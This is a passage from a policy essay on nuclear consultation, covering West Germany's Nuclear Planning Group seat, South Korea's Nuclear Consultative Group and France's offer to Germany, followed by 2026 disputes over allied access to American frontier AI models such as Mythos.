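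A milder version of the coercion thesis fits the evidence better. German leaders feared isolation, whether or not anyone had threatened them. Brandt warned that if Bonn stayed outside the treaty, no one would show solidarity with it or defend it. In mid-1968 Egon Bahr wrote that straining relations with "our protector, the United States" would be serious, and that other allies would drift away as they signed. Kiesinger had said in 1966, more than a year before Rostow's warning, that Bonn could not reject a non-proliferation treaty. Lanoszka accepts that this diffuse pressure limited how long Bonn could hold out.

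Consultation has a place even in Gerzhoy's theory, because the threat works only if it comes with an assurance. In the same conversation, Rostow told Barzel that the Soviets had tried to do away with "the McNamara committee", that Washington would not allow it, and that the Soviets now knew they could not raise the question of nuclear consultation. West Germany's seat on the committee was thus one of the things Bonn could expect to keep if it complied.

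Miller wonders how much consultation mattered. He notes that Gerzhoy treats troops and consultation as the key assurances but doesn't show how many troops or what kind of consultation an ally needs. In Gerzhoy's own account, Johnson's decision to abandon the MLF weakened American assurances so much that Bonn again considered acquiring nuclear weapons. If that is right, consultation was a weaker assurance than the hardware it replaced.

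### Troops and the American guarantee

Perhaps the American guarantee restrained West Germany more than consultation did. If so, German interest in nuclear weapons should have risen when the Americans seemed likely to leave and fallen when they seemed likely to stay. Lanoszka thinks that allies watch troop levels more closely than anything else, including the nuclear weapons stationed on their soil. In the fall of 1956, Adenauer wrote that American troops would be gone from Germany within four years at most. Lanoszka links such fears to West Germany's early interest in nuclear weapons.

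Later events fit this explanation less well. In 1967, the year of the first NPG meeting, the United States, Britain and West Germany settled their dispute over the cost of the troops in a deal that allowed Washington to withdraw 35,000 military personnel. Bonn did not respond by moving toward a bomb, and two years later it signed the treaty. But the 1967 deal also ended a dispute that might have led to larger cuts, so German officials may have found it reassuring as well as worrying.

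Fear of withdrawal did make some West German officials more reluctant to sign. The American embassy reported that a growing number of people in the foreign office thought further troop cuts were inevitable. They wanted safeguards against Soviet nuclear blackmail before West Germany bound itself.

Lutsch gives the guarantee a larger and steadier role. He writes that successive governments in Bonn knew they could not protect themselves against the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons of their own, and that the benefits of American protection "dramatically outweighed" any temptation to follow Britain and France. This is a good reason never to start a weapons program, but it explains less about why Bonn signed in 1969 rather than 1968, since the guarantee was in place in both years.

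### Comparisons with other allies

Researchers have tried to measure the effect of guarantees by comparing many countries, and the simplest counts show that many allies considered nuclear weapons anyway. Gerzhoy finds that 12 of 27 American clients explored or pursued them during the Cold War despite American protection. Lanoszka counts about thirty states that have at least considered getting nuclear weapons since 1945, more than half of them aligned with the United States. By the 1970s, five of NATO's fourteen members besides the United States had considered it, compared with one of the Warsaw Pact's seven members.

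These figures don't show that guarantees fail, because the United States tends to protect countries that face serious threats, and those countries have the most reason to want a bomb. A fair test would compare each ally with a similar country that faced the same danger without protection, but few such countries exist. The results also depend on how a researcher distinguishes between considering, exploring and pursuing nuclear weapons. West Germany is a borderline case, and Miller notes that many data sets on proliferation leave it out.

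Studies also differ in which part of an alliance they examine. Miller criticizes Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber's well-known 2014 article on security guarantees and allied proliferation for considering only how a protector reassures its allies. Readers cannot tell from such a study whether an ally refrained from seeking nuclear weapons because it felt safe or because it had been warned.

The effect of consultation is even harder to isolate. West Germany had a treaty guarantee from 1955, and it already had American troops and warheads on its soil when the NPG first met. To measure what the seat added, a researcher would need several allies with the same guarantee and the same exposure to attack, some with a seat and some without. NATO offers almost no such cases. Belgium and Denmark had the guarantee and at first no seat, but neither was pressing for nuclear weapons. West Germany also got its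 seat within months of a change of government in Bonn and the superpowers' agreement on the core of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so even comparing the years before and after 1967 would not separate the effects of the three.

Japan is the most useful comparison because it had an American guarantee but no counterpart to the NPG. According to Lanoszka, China's first nuclear test in 1964 and American disengagement from Vietnam made Japanese leaders doubt the guarantee, and they invested in technology that would keep a weapon within reach. Yet Japan signed the NPT in 1970 and ratified it in 1976, on almost the same timetable as West Germany. Japan differed in other ways, including its pacifist constitution and the memory of Hiroshima, but its record suggests that an exposed and technically capable ally could accept the treaty without a seat in nuclear planning.

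### Détente and two changes of government

Domestic politics best explains when West Germany signed the treaty. Kiesinger's coalition, formed in December 1966, was divided over it from the start. In February 1967 Strauss, who led the Christian Social Union (CSU), the Bavarian sister party of the Christian Democrats, wrote to Kiesinger that he would "fight against" the treaty, and made clear that the government could not join it while he was a minister. According to Payne (2026), in *German Nuclear Independence from Washington?*, he feared that it would leave Germany "boxed in". Other conservatives called it a superpower diktat and a new Yalta. Kiesinger could not sign without risking his government, so he put off the decision.

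Brandt wanted to sign the NPT for the sake of relations with the East. On 15 July 1968 he wrote to Kiesinger that the "credibility of our détente policy" depended on it and urged him to sign by early autumn. The Soviet bloc wanted three things from Bonn before it would take the new policy seriously: acceptance of the postwar border between East Germany and Poland, an end to the rule against relations with states that recognized East Germany, and a signature on the treaty. The invasion of Czechoslovakia, five weeks after Brandt's letter, hardened opinion against all three, and the coalition stayed deadlocked for another year.

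The election of 28 September 1969 ended the deadlock over the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Brandt formed a government with the Free Democrats, so he no longer needed conservative votes in the cabinet, and West Germany signed the treaty two months after the election. It concluded a separate treaty with the Soviet Union in 1970. If Brandt's party had lost in 1969, West Germany would probably have signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty later, perhaps after more concessions.

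But the election does not explain why Brandt's opponents also came to think that West Germany would have to sign the treaty. Kiesinger admitted in 1969 that, in the end, nothing could be done against a superpower. The number of skeptics willing to accept the treaty had been growing slowly before Brandt became chancellor, although one American diplomat reported in November 1967 that not one of the "50 or 60 top politicians and officials" supported it.

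Concessions on the Non-Proliferation Treaty made it easier for West Germany to accept, because they dealt with objections that a seat in the NPG could not have met. Bonn had feared that international inspectors, perhaps including Soviet ones, would spy on its civilian nuclear industry, which was among the most advanced in the world. The superpowers agreed that Euratom, the European Community's own nuclear agency, could carry out the inspections. In April 1967 the Americans heard that Kiesinger wanted a time limit, perhaps fifteen years, to make the treaty acceptable to his party. The draft then had no limit, and the final treaty ran for 25 years before its members had to decide whether to extend it. Washington, speaking only for itself, also accepted that a future European federation could inherit British or French nuclear weapons.

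The change of government in 1966 had a smaller effect. It made it easier for West Germany to drop its demand for a joint nuclear force, but it did not lead the country to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The NPG and détente may have supported each other. Lanoszka finds that Brandt thought his Eastern policy needed strong ties to NATO to succeed. A government making concessions to Moscow could point to its place in NATO's inner circle as proof that it was not drifting toward neutrality. However, no record from 1969 shows Brandt giving this as a reason to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the connection is plausible but unproven.

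### How much restraint was there to buy?

Lutsch doubts that West Germany had much nuclear ambition to restrain. In his view, Bonn had neither the intention nor the interest to build a bomb. It pursued what he calls "limited nuclear revisionism", seeking more influence over nuclear weapons inside NATO without becoming a nuclear power. The NPT put West Germany's existing non-nuclear status into law but did not stop a program that would otherwise have gone ahead.

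Documents from the 1960s, including Hughes's 1966 paper, support him. In February 1969 Schröder, then defense minister and a critic of the treaty, told Melvin Laird that there was no question of Germany having national authority over nuclear weapons or producing its own, whether or not Bonn signed.

Ministers who depended on American protection would have said this to an American in any case. Miller finds that Gerzhoy "convincingly demonstrates" a German interest in acquiring nuclear weapons, and German politicians sometimes used that possibility as leverage. While the MLF was under discussion, they hinted that its failure could encourage nationalism in West Germany. The two sides are also partly discussing different years and different kinds of interest. Gerzhoy begins in 1954, when Adenauer and later Strauss could still hope for several kinds of access to nuclear weapons. By the time the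 NPG existed, the evidence suggests that the government wanted to keep a legal option open and avoid permanent second-class status, neither of which requires a plan to build a bomb.

On that reading, the NPG seat had less effect than the phrase "instead of nuclear weapons" implies. Even without the NPG, West Germany would almost certainly have had no bomb in 1975, because Washington, London and Moscow had already made the joint force impossible. The seat probably made it easier for Bonn to stop asking for that force, and then to accept a treaty that made its non-nuclear position permanent. West Germany also kept its nuclear technology, and by the 1970s it had impressive facilities for enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, the two routes to the material for a bomb.

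### Conditions under which the seat helped

Five circumstances seem to have made the seat useful in the West German case. All five were present at once, so the case cannot show which were essential.

Bonn knew it depended on the United States for protection. Even Bahr, who wanted a more independent policy toward the East, warned in 1968 about straining relations with Washington. A less dependent government could have treated the seat as an insult and rejected it. De Gaulle refused to join the committee, but France had its own nuclear weapons by then.

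West Germany was also already bound by its 1954 pledge, and breaking it would have brought a strong reaction from its West European allies and both superpowers. McNamara was therefore offering Bonn a substitute for nuclear weapons it had never owned, which is much easier than persuading a country to surrender a working program.

Bonn could not get a better alternative. The allies would not agree on a joint fleet, and Alberque records that Johnson had warned Erhard in 1964 not to pursue a force shared by Bonn and Washington alone. France was also an unlikely partner. Badalassi and Gloriant describe nuclear questions as a real taboo between Bonn and Paris after France left NATO's military structure in 1966. In the Starfighter dispute, however, Bonn had the choice of keeping its nuclear-capable aircraft, so it fought to keep them and did not accept talks about nuclear planning as compensation.

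The seat also gave West Germany a status that voters and other governments could see. A 1962 State Department assessment found that the Germans were thinking about the spread of nuclear weapons "more in political than in strategic terms" and would not accept arrangements that placed them below Britain and France. A permanent place beside the British and American defense ministers only partly eased that concern about rank, and Strauss called the NPT a Versailles "of cosmic proportions".

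Finally, the Americans gave their allies useful information. Before the NPG existed, McNamara told ministers how many warheads were in their own countries, and in April 1968 Harlan Cleveland, the American ambassador to NATO, reported an "unusual intimacy" in the group's discussions of doubts and common problems. German ministers changed their views after some of these talks, including those on nuclear land mines. If the Americans had offered only a seat at meetings and a communiqué, von Hassel and Schröder would have noticed, and Bonn would have had little reason to spend two years making sure that the treaty let it keep its place in the group.

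## Nuclear consultation offered to South Korea and within Europe, 2023 to 2026

West Germany got its NPG seat while several other pressures were also pushing it toward restraint, which here means going without a national nuclear weapon. Its case alone therefore cannot show how much the seat mattered. Two recent cases offer a partial check. In 2023 the United States offered nuclear consultation to South Korea, which has the industry to build a bomb and a public that mostly wants one. In 2026 France offered it to Germany, which already sat in the NPG but had begun to doubt the American guarantee.

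### The Washington Declaration

On 26 April 2023 President Joe Biden and President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea issued a joint statement known as the Washington Declaration. The central exchange is in one paragraph of the Biden administration's *Joint Statement by President Biden and President Yoon Suk Yeol* (2023). South Korea expressed "full confidence" in American protection, the United States promised to "make every effort to consult" South Korea on any possible use of nuclear weapons on the Korean Peninsula, and Yoon then reaffirmed his country's commitment to the NPT. The two presidents also created a Nuclear Consultative Group (NCG) to discuss nuclear and strategic planning.

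In the 1960s Bonn and Washington left unspoken the link between West Germany's seat in the Nuclear Planning Group and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). This time Washington wanted Seoul's non-nuclear commitment in writing, according to Perry World House's *Breaking Bad*. But South Korea had already made that commitment by joining the NPT in 1975, so Yoon gave up nothing new.

The American promise to make "every effort" to consult was weaker than Washington's 1968 undertaking to Bonn, because it let the president judge whether there was time, much as the Athens Guidelines did.

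South Korea also has less to bargain with than West Germany had. The United States removed its last nuclear weapons from the country in 1991, and South Korean forces have no role in delivering American warheads. Under conventional-nuclear integration, they would give conventional support to an American nuclear operation. Seoul therefore cannot refuse to deliver American warheads, or refuse to let warheads on its soil be replaced, as Bonn did with the Lance missile. Because the United States is the only other member of its consultative group, South Korea does not have to compete with other allies for American attention, but it also cannot join forces with one of them, as Bonn did with London over the 1969 guidelines.

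### Seven meetings

The NCG was originally supposed to meet four times a year at the assistant secretary level, Aju Daily reported in 2023. It first met in July 2023, and its seventh meeting is due in Washington on 7 and 8 December 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea, US to hold strategic talks on N.K. nuclear deterrence* (2026). That is about twice a year, as often as the early NPG met. But defense ministers attended the NPG, while a South Korean deputy minister and an American deputy assistant secretary lead the NCG.

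The group has continued to meet through changes of president in both countries. Its fourth meeting was in January 2025. The fifth came eleven months later, and The Korea Times' *US reaffirms extended deterrence commitment to S. Korea under Trump's 2nd term* (2025) describes it as the first of Donald Trump's second term. The joint statement from that meeting did not mention North Korea. The statement after the sixth, in June 2026, restored the reference to the North's nuclear threat and named denuclearizing the North as a shared goal, as Herald Business' *Seoul and Washington push back against China's tacit acceptance* points out.

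Much of the work looks like the "nuclear education" McNamara wanted for the Germans. South Korean and American officials have taken part in a Nuclear Deterrence Immersion Course, a simulation and table-top exercises, according to the Department of War's *Joint Press Statement on the Fifth Nuclear Consultative Group Meeting* (2025). They also work on how the two governments would consult in a nuclear crisis. In June 2026 the two delegations signed rules for protecting the information they exchange, according to the department's *Joint Press Statement on the Sixth Nuclear Consultative Group Meeting* (2026). The group had existed for almost three years by then, which suggests that the two governments have been slow to share secrets. McNamara, by contrast, gave his allies warhead numbers at the first working session of the Special Committee.

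### What South Koreans tell pollsters

If consultation reduced South Koreans' desire for nuclear weapons, support for acquiring them should have fallen after April 2023. It did in one series of polls, for about a year. The East Asia Institute, a Seoul think tank, and the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo asked whether South Korea should develop its own nuclear weapons if North Korea refuses to give up its arsenal. The Korea Daily's *Support for South Korea’s nuclear armament grows as confidence in U.S. waning* gives the results. The Asan Institute, another think tank, has asked a simpler question since 2010 and published its latest figures in *South Koreans and Their Neighbors 2026* (2026). The Korea Times' *65% of S. Koreans support nuclear armament* (2026) reports Gallup Korea's August 2026 poll.

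| Pollster | Question | Support before the Declaration | Support after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Asia Institute | Should South Korea develop its own weapons if the North refuses to give up its arsenal? | 69.6% (2022) | 58.5% (2023), 71.4% (August 2024) |
| Asan Institute | Opinion of "the statement that South Korea should develop nuclear weapons" | 64.3% (November 2022) | 70.9% (2024), 76.2% (2025), 80% (February 2026) |
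| Gallup Korea | Should South Korea possess nuclear weapons independently? | No figure used here | 65% (August 2026) |

The eleven-point fall in 2023 is the best evidence that the Declaration affected opinion, but some of it may have had other causes. Asan's figure had already dropped six points between March and November 2022, before anyone had announced a consultative group. The Korea Institute for National Unification, a government think tank, found support at about 60 percent in a survey released in June 2023, down ten points in a year and a half, according to The Asia Business Daily's *60% of Citizens Support Nuclear Armament*. Most of that period also came before the Declaration.

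Asan and Gallup asked different questions, so the gap between Asan's 80 percent and Gallup's 65 percent does not mean that support fell during 2026. In the Gallup poll, even 60 percent of the governing Democratic Party's supporters favored a South Korean bomb.

Doubt about the United States does not explain the trend well either. Between March 2025 and February 2026, the share of Asan's respondents who thought the United States would answer a North Korean nuclear attack on the South with nuclear weapons rose from 48.9 to 59.1 percent. Support for a South Korean bomb rose too. These national totals do not show whether the same people changed their minds on both questions, but they are some evidence against the idea that reassurance reduces demand for a bomb.

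Some of the South Korean demand for nuclear weapons seems to be about status, as it was in Bonn. Researchers at Seoul National University described possible consequences of going nuclear and asked people whether they would support it. Support was 61.8 percent when the consequence was joining the "nuclear club" and 52.6 percent when it was being able to counter North Korea alone. Gallup found that 58 percent of those who saw no risk of the North starting a war still wanted the weapons. A committee of deputies offers little to people who want their country to rank with Britain and France.

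Support for a bomb falls when pollsters mention the possible consequences. When Asan told respondents that a bomb could lead to international sanctions, support fell from 80 to 63 percent. When it raised the possible withdrawal of American troops, support fell to 52.2 percent, the lowest figure for the three consequences it tested. This fits Lanoszka's view that allies care more about troops than about anything else the protector provides. But support despite sanctions had been only 54.7 percent in November 2022, according to The Asia Business Daily's *64% of Citizens Support 'Independent Nuclear Development'*, so South Koreans seem to have become more willing to accept sanctions since the Declaration.

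South Korean elites are less supportive of a national bomb than the public. In early 2024 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, sent a poll to more than 1,000 South Korean legislators, officials, academics and business leaders. Of those who replied, 66 percent did not favor a national bomb, according to Perry World House. They are the group most likely to know what the NCG does, but without a similar poll from before 2023, there is no way to tell whether the NCG changed their views or they were always more cautious.

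### Enrichment and submarines

South Korea has kept its NPT commitment while asking the United States for nuclear technology other than weapons. After a summit between Trump and President Lee Jae Myung in October 2025, South Korea began pursuing conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines, according to The Korea Times' *Majority of Americans support S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine project* (2026).

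It also wants to revise the "123 Agreement", which governs civil nuclear cooperation with the United States and restricts what South Korea can do with American-supplied nuclear material. The dispute is over enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel. The Korea Times' *Vice FM meets US Stimson Center delegation to discuss alliance* (2026) reports that the vice foreign minister, Park Yoon-joo, met a delegation from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, in September 2026, and that their talks touched on the agreement and the submarines. President Yoon had reaffirmed South Korea's commitment to the agreement in the Washington Declaration.

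These requests are compatible with the NPT, which allows enrichment under inspection and does not ban nuclear propulsion. South Korea also has civilian reasons to want its own fuel supply. But an enrichment plant would reduce the time a later government needed to build a bomb, if it wanted one. South Korea is asking for a position closer to the one West Germany held in the 1970s, inside the treaty but with the technical means to build a bomb if it left.

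Since 2023, South Korea has stayed in the NPT even though most of its voters want a bomb, and the NCG has not lowered that support for long. This record is not evidence of what Seoul would have done without the NCG. No South Korean government was openly building a weapon in 2023, so the group had no program to stop. South Korea also depends on American troops and foreign trade, which gave it strong reasons for restraint before the Declaration. That restraint might not last if a neighbor acquired nuclear weapons. *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* (Dang, 2026) reports a 2026 survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which found that support for nuclear weapons could rise quickly in South Korea or Japan if the other acquired them first.

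### The French offer to Germany

France promised in 1986 to consult Bonn, but there was no working procedure for doing so. It went further on 2 March 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would build more warheads, stop publishing their number, and allow its nuclear air forces to deploy temporarily in other countries (Flatoff 2026, *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation*).

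On the same day, Macron and Chancellor Friedrich Merz announced a "high-ranking nuclear steering group". Under the *Joint declaration of President Macron and Chancellor Merz* (2026), the group is to discuss doctrine and the right mix of conventional forces, missile defense and French nuclear weapons. According to the German government (2026), the chancellor and the president chair it together, their foreign and defense ministries take part, and its discussions are confidential. Germany therefore has a more senior representative in this group than in the NPG, to which it sends its defense minister.

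The practical steps so far are small. In July 2026 two nuclear-capable French Rafale jets refueled in the air alongside two German Eurofighters on the way to Nörvenich, a German air base near Cologne. Merz promised that German conventional forces would join a French nuclear exercise before the end of the year. They would support another country's nuclear operation, much as South Korea has agreed to do with its own conventional forces.

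Germany is also not buying a share in the French arsenal, whereas under the MLF Bonn would have paid heavily and become a joint owner. Macron said, "The funding for the French nuclear program will always be provided by France," according to Xinhua's *German, French leaders pledge closer defense cooperation* (2026).

Britain's main new arrangement in these years was the Northwood Declaration, signed with France in July 2025, which set up a steering group to coordinate the two countries' nuclear policy, capabilities and operations. Senior officials held the group's first meeting in Paris that December, according to the UK government's *New UK-France Nuclear Steering Group Meets to Advance Cooperation Under Northwood Declaration* (2025). Germany has no seat in the group, and its regular place to discuss British weapons is still the NPG.

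In their March declaration, France and Germany undertook to keep complying with the NPT (German government, *Gemeinsame Erklärung von Staatspräsident Macron und Bundeskanzler Merz*, 2026). The German government repeated this commitment in July in *DFVSR staerkt strategische Zusammenarbeit von Deutschland und Frankreich* (2026) and added that the French arrangement does not replace NATO's American-led deterrent, in which Germany still takes part. According to OSW's *Germany and nuclear deterrence* (2026), Merz had set similar terms in February and also wanted to avoid different levels of security for different parts of Europe. Germany's position relies on the reading of the treaty that West Germany secured in the 1960s, which allows consultation.

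### A seat behind a doubted guarantee

*France, Germany create panel to advance shared nuclear deterrence plans* (Höller, 2026) reports that German doubts about American reliability were part of the background to the French arrangement, although a senior Pentagon official's comments suggested that Washington tacitly supported it. On 18 June 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, gave allies further reason to worry when he told NATO's defense ministers that American contributions to the alliance would fall if others did not spend enough on defense.

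On the same day, the NPG issued its first statement since 2007, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plans Review of Force Posture in Europe*. In the text NATO published, the ministers called the alliance's strategic nuclear forces "the supreme guarantee of Allied security". They did not explain why they were issuing a statement after nineteen years without one. They may have wanted to reassure the public, warn Russia, or both, and neither would have seemed as urgent if everyone had taken the guarantee for granted.

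South Korea has had a similar experience. The Taiwanese journalist 詹 (2026) reports in *韓國民調* that in August 2026 Trump ordered a sharp cut in the allies' main annual military exercise. The NCG is still due to meet in December. Its officials can keep planning how American nuclear forces and South Korean conventional forces would fight together, but they cannot settle whether an American president would order the American forces to fight.

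An NPG seat loses part of its value in these circumstances, because influence over a wartime decision is worth little if Washington might stay out of the war. That influence was always the weakest part of what Bonn received. Germany can still learn in the NPG what the Americans and the British are planning, and can object before they decide. That is useful even to a government that doubts American promises, and perhaps more useful than before, since such a government needs early warning of a change in policy. Berlin has kept its NPG seat and taken a second one with France.

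## Allied access to American frontier AI in 2026

In 2026 allies had no equivalent of the NPG for American frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). They usually learned what the US government or an American company had decided, and then asked for changes.

Some allies asked to use a model, some asked for information about it, and some asked to test it. Requests for a say in who gets a model are the hardest to find in the record. That would have been the closest equivalent to a seat on the NPG.

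### Mythos and the first requests

In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners, through a program called Project Glasswing. OpenAI, a rival developer, ran a similar program called Daybreak. The two companies chose the members themselves, as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) explains.

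Allies wanted Mythos because it could help them find flaws in the software that runs their hospitals and power stations before attackers did. In one US government test, it found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours, according to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026). The same skill is useful to attackers, and security experts feared that Mythos could speed up attacks on banks.

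By early June, selected organizations in more than 15 countries were using Mythos to scan their own systems. They included health care, communications, power and water providers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. Stanciuc writes that only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate the model at first, while American agencies were trying it out for both cyber defense and digital espionage. EU institutions openly demanded access so that they could study what the model would mean for member states.

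At this stage the Europeans were mostly petitioning a company. Washington had not yet formally restricted anything, and Anthropic could say yes or no.

### The June 2026 export order

That changed at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday, 12 June, when Anthropic received a government letter directing it to cut off two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", including its own employees. Fable 5 was a related model that Anthropic had released to the general public with stronger safeguards. To be sure of complying, the company switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the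 letter.

The letter cited national security but did not describe the problem. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting around Fable's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique turned up a few minor, known flaws, and it argued that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but its account is more detailed than the government's letter.

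There is no sign that Washington consulted any ally before issuing the order, which, as Anthropic described it, made no exception for allied governments. This seems to include Britain, which knew a good deal about the safeguards that worried Washington. In the weeks before Fable's launch, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had helped the US government and private testers attack those safeguards, and together they had spent thousands of hours on the work.

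The Athens Guidelines of 1962 promised allies consultation on nuclear weapons if time allowed. Allies had no comparable promise on AI models, although a dispute about a commercial model with hundreds of millions of users probably left more time for consultation than a Soviet attack would have.

### Évian and the "trusted partners"

Allied leaders had a chance to complain three days later, at the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France. On the sidelines of the opening dinner on 15 June, representatives of several countries talked with the Americans, mainly Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, about letting "trusted partners" use the most advanced American models despite the order. One diplomat told Reuters that the partners could be countries or companies. The difference is important because a company with access can protect its own network, but its government may learn nothing from that access.

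A White House official said the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies". In the contacts reported so far, the allies were asking for relief from a decision Washington had already made.

Two days after the dinner, at a closed lunch with President Trump and other leaders, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed something broader, a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested an international forum for testing. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, reports that Canada was in favor and that nobody made a binding commitment. The account comes from two people who spoke anonymously to the American broadcaster CNBC.

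The coalition came closer than anything else discussed at Évian to offering allies a say, but that say would have been over general standards. A country can help write a standard for testing models and still get no advance notice of the next export order.

On 25 June, while both models were still switched off, the European Commission signed the Pax Silica Declaration for the EU. Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI. *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (European Commission, 2026) describes it as improving coordination among "trusted allies and partners". When The National (2026) asked about the Anthropic restrictions at a Pax Silica event in Washington that day, a State Department representative answered that "ensuring American technology dominance and protecting critical technologies are not mutually exclusive". Jacob Helberg, who runs Pax Silica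 at the State Department, did not respond to the newspaper's questions about Anthropic.

The next day the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for release to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter that Fortune (2026) describes. Diplomats had been using the same phrase in Évian. But *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the first organizations to get the model back were American.

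On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls, and Lutnick publicly confirmed it, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic and the administration also continued with Glasswing, which the company had earlier said would bring Mythos to 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries. Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

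Ordinary users lost access for less than three weeks. Foreign organizations that had been using Mythos waited longer, and their governments learned that an American department could cut off access in an evening.

### Ankara and the new gatekeeper

NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. Three days earlier, Politico had reported that Trump would arrive with unusual leverage, because Washington was deciding which allies could use the most advanced AI. Stanciuc expected the official program to barely mention the subject and the argument to stay in informal conversations. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, was one of the few officials to discuss it on the record. She argued that NATO had to adapt, and that allies could have every capability their adversaries had if they moved first.

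NATO's defense ministers met as the Nuclear Planning Group on 18 June, six days after the export order, but they had no equivalent meeting scheduled on access to Mythos.

In mid-July the White House became more involved in choosing who got new models. Two people told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which companies and other bodies could have them. A White House official denied that the administration approved private companies' releases. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Glasswing and Daybreak partner lists now needed government approval under a program called Gold Eagle, although the White House called participation voluntary. The administration had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

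If CNBC's sources are right, an ally that wanted early access now had to satisfy Washington as well as the company. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* calls membership in the trusted partner program perhaps one of "the hottest tickets in corporate America", but American companies had trouble understanding how the program worked. Allied governments probably did not find it easier.

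The change had one advantage for allies. By July, the US government was closer to being able to promise them access to Mythos, which it could not have done when Anthropic chose its own partners.

### The EU gets in and Britain is told to wait

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Mythos 5 by 10 September, three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). This was a gain for the EU, which had been asking for access since before the June order. ENISA could now see for itself what the model could do.

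But within weeks of gaining access, the EU was one version behind. By late September Anthropic had a newer model, Mythos 5.1, which its announcement described as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". The company was working with the US government to add more domestic and foreign partners as quickly as possible.

Britain, previously among the best-placed allies, also had to wait. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report the next day. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, adds that Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute.

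A senior American official told Politico that the developers were American companies and that Washington had followed the same policy with every new frontier model. The administration wanted to be sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models. This makes some sense, because if a model can find security flaws in American networks, each additional holder is a risk until someone fixes them. But Britain could make the same argument about its own networks, and a delay that protects the United States may leave an ally exposed for longer.

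The claim that this had always been the policy is harder to assess. In the weeks before Fable's launch in June, Anthropic worked with both the American government and the British institute. The Americans may have gone first then too, but Anthropic's statement does not mention a sequence.

Britain set up the institute in 2023, and leading developers had voluntarily let it test their models before release. Bloomberg described it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. Its money and expertise made companies want to work with it, but gave it no right of access to their models. Britain had an American promise that emergency use of bases on its soil would be a joint decision, but its AI testing relied on the goodwill of two companies, and Washington could interrupt it with a request.

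The interruption may have been short. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed itself and that developers could again share models with the institute before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried a Reuters account of the Telegraph story. Reuters had received no immediate reply from representatives of Trump, OpenAI or Anthropic, so the evidence for the reversal is one newspaper's report. Even if the report is correct, Britain's access still depends on the companies choosing to share their models and on Washington continuing to let them.

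### Pax Silica and its working groups

The largest allied grouping on AI, Pax Silica, covers the inputs needed to build and run AI models. Seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration when it began in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. According to ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, 25 countries had signed by August 2026, and 35 had signed a separate statement on AI opportunity.

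Both texts are broad. The *Pax Silica Declaration* calls a reliable supply chain "indispensable to our mutual economic security". The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* expresses a wish for collaboration built on trust and an approach to AI that promotes entrepreneurship and innovation.

On 15 November the State Department also released the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists ten signatories: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the same week. The signatories want to keep key technologies away from hostile actors who could use them to gain a military or intelligence advantage.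 *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026) interprets the timing as a message to China, days before Trump was due to meet the Chinese leadership in Shenzhen. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, criticized closed and exclusive circles in response.

The declaration defines its subject widely, as 金融界's *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》* (2026) sets out. "Sensitive technologies" include software, materials and technical knowledge, as well as the parts, raw materials and manufacturing methods behind them. "Critical infrastructure" runs from ports and power systems to digital platforms. The State Department also plans five working groups:

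- policy frameworks that encourage innovation
- the use of AI in key industries
- cooperation on supply chains
- a supply chain security center
- technology security and resilience

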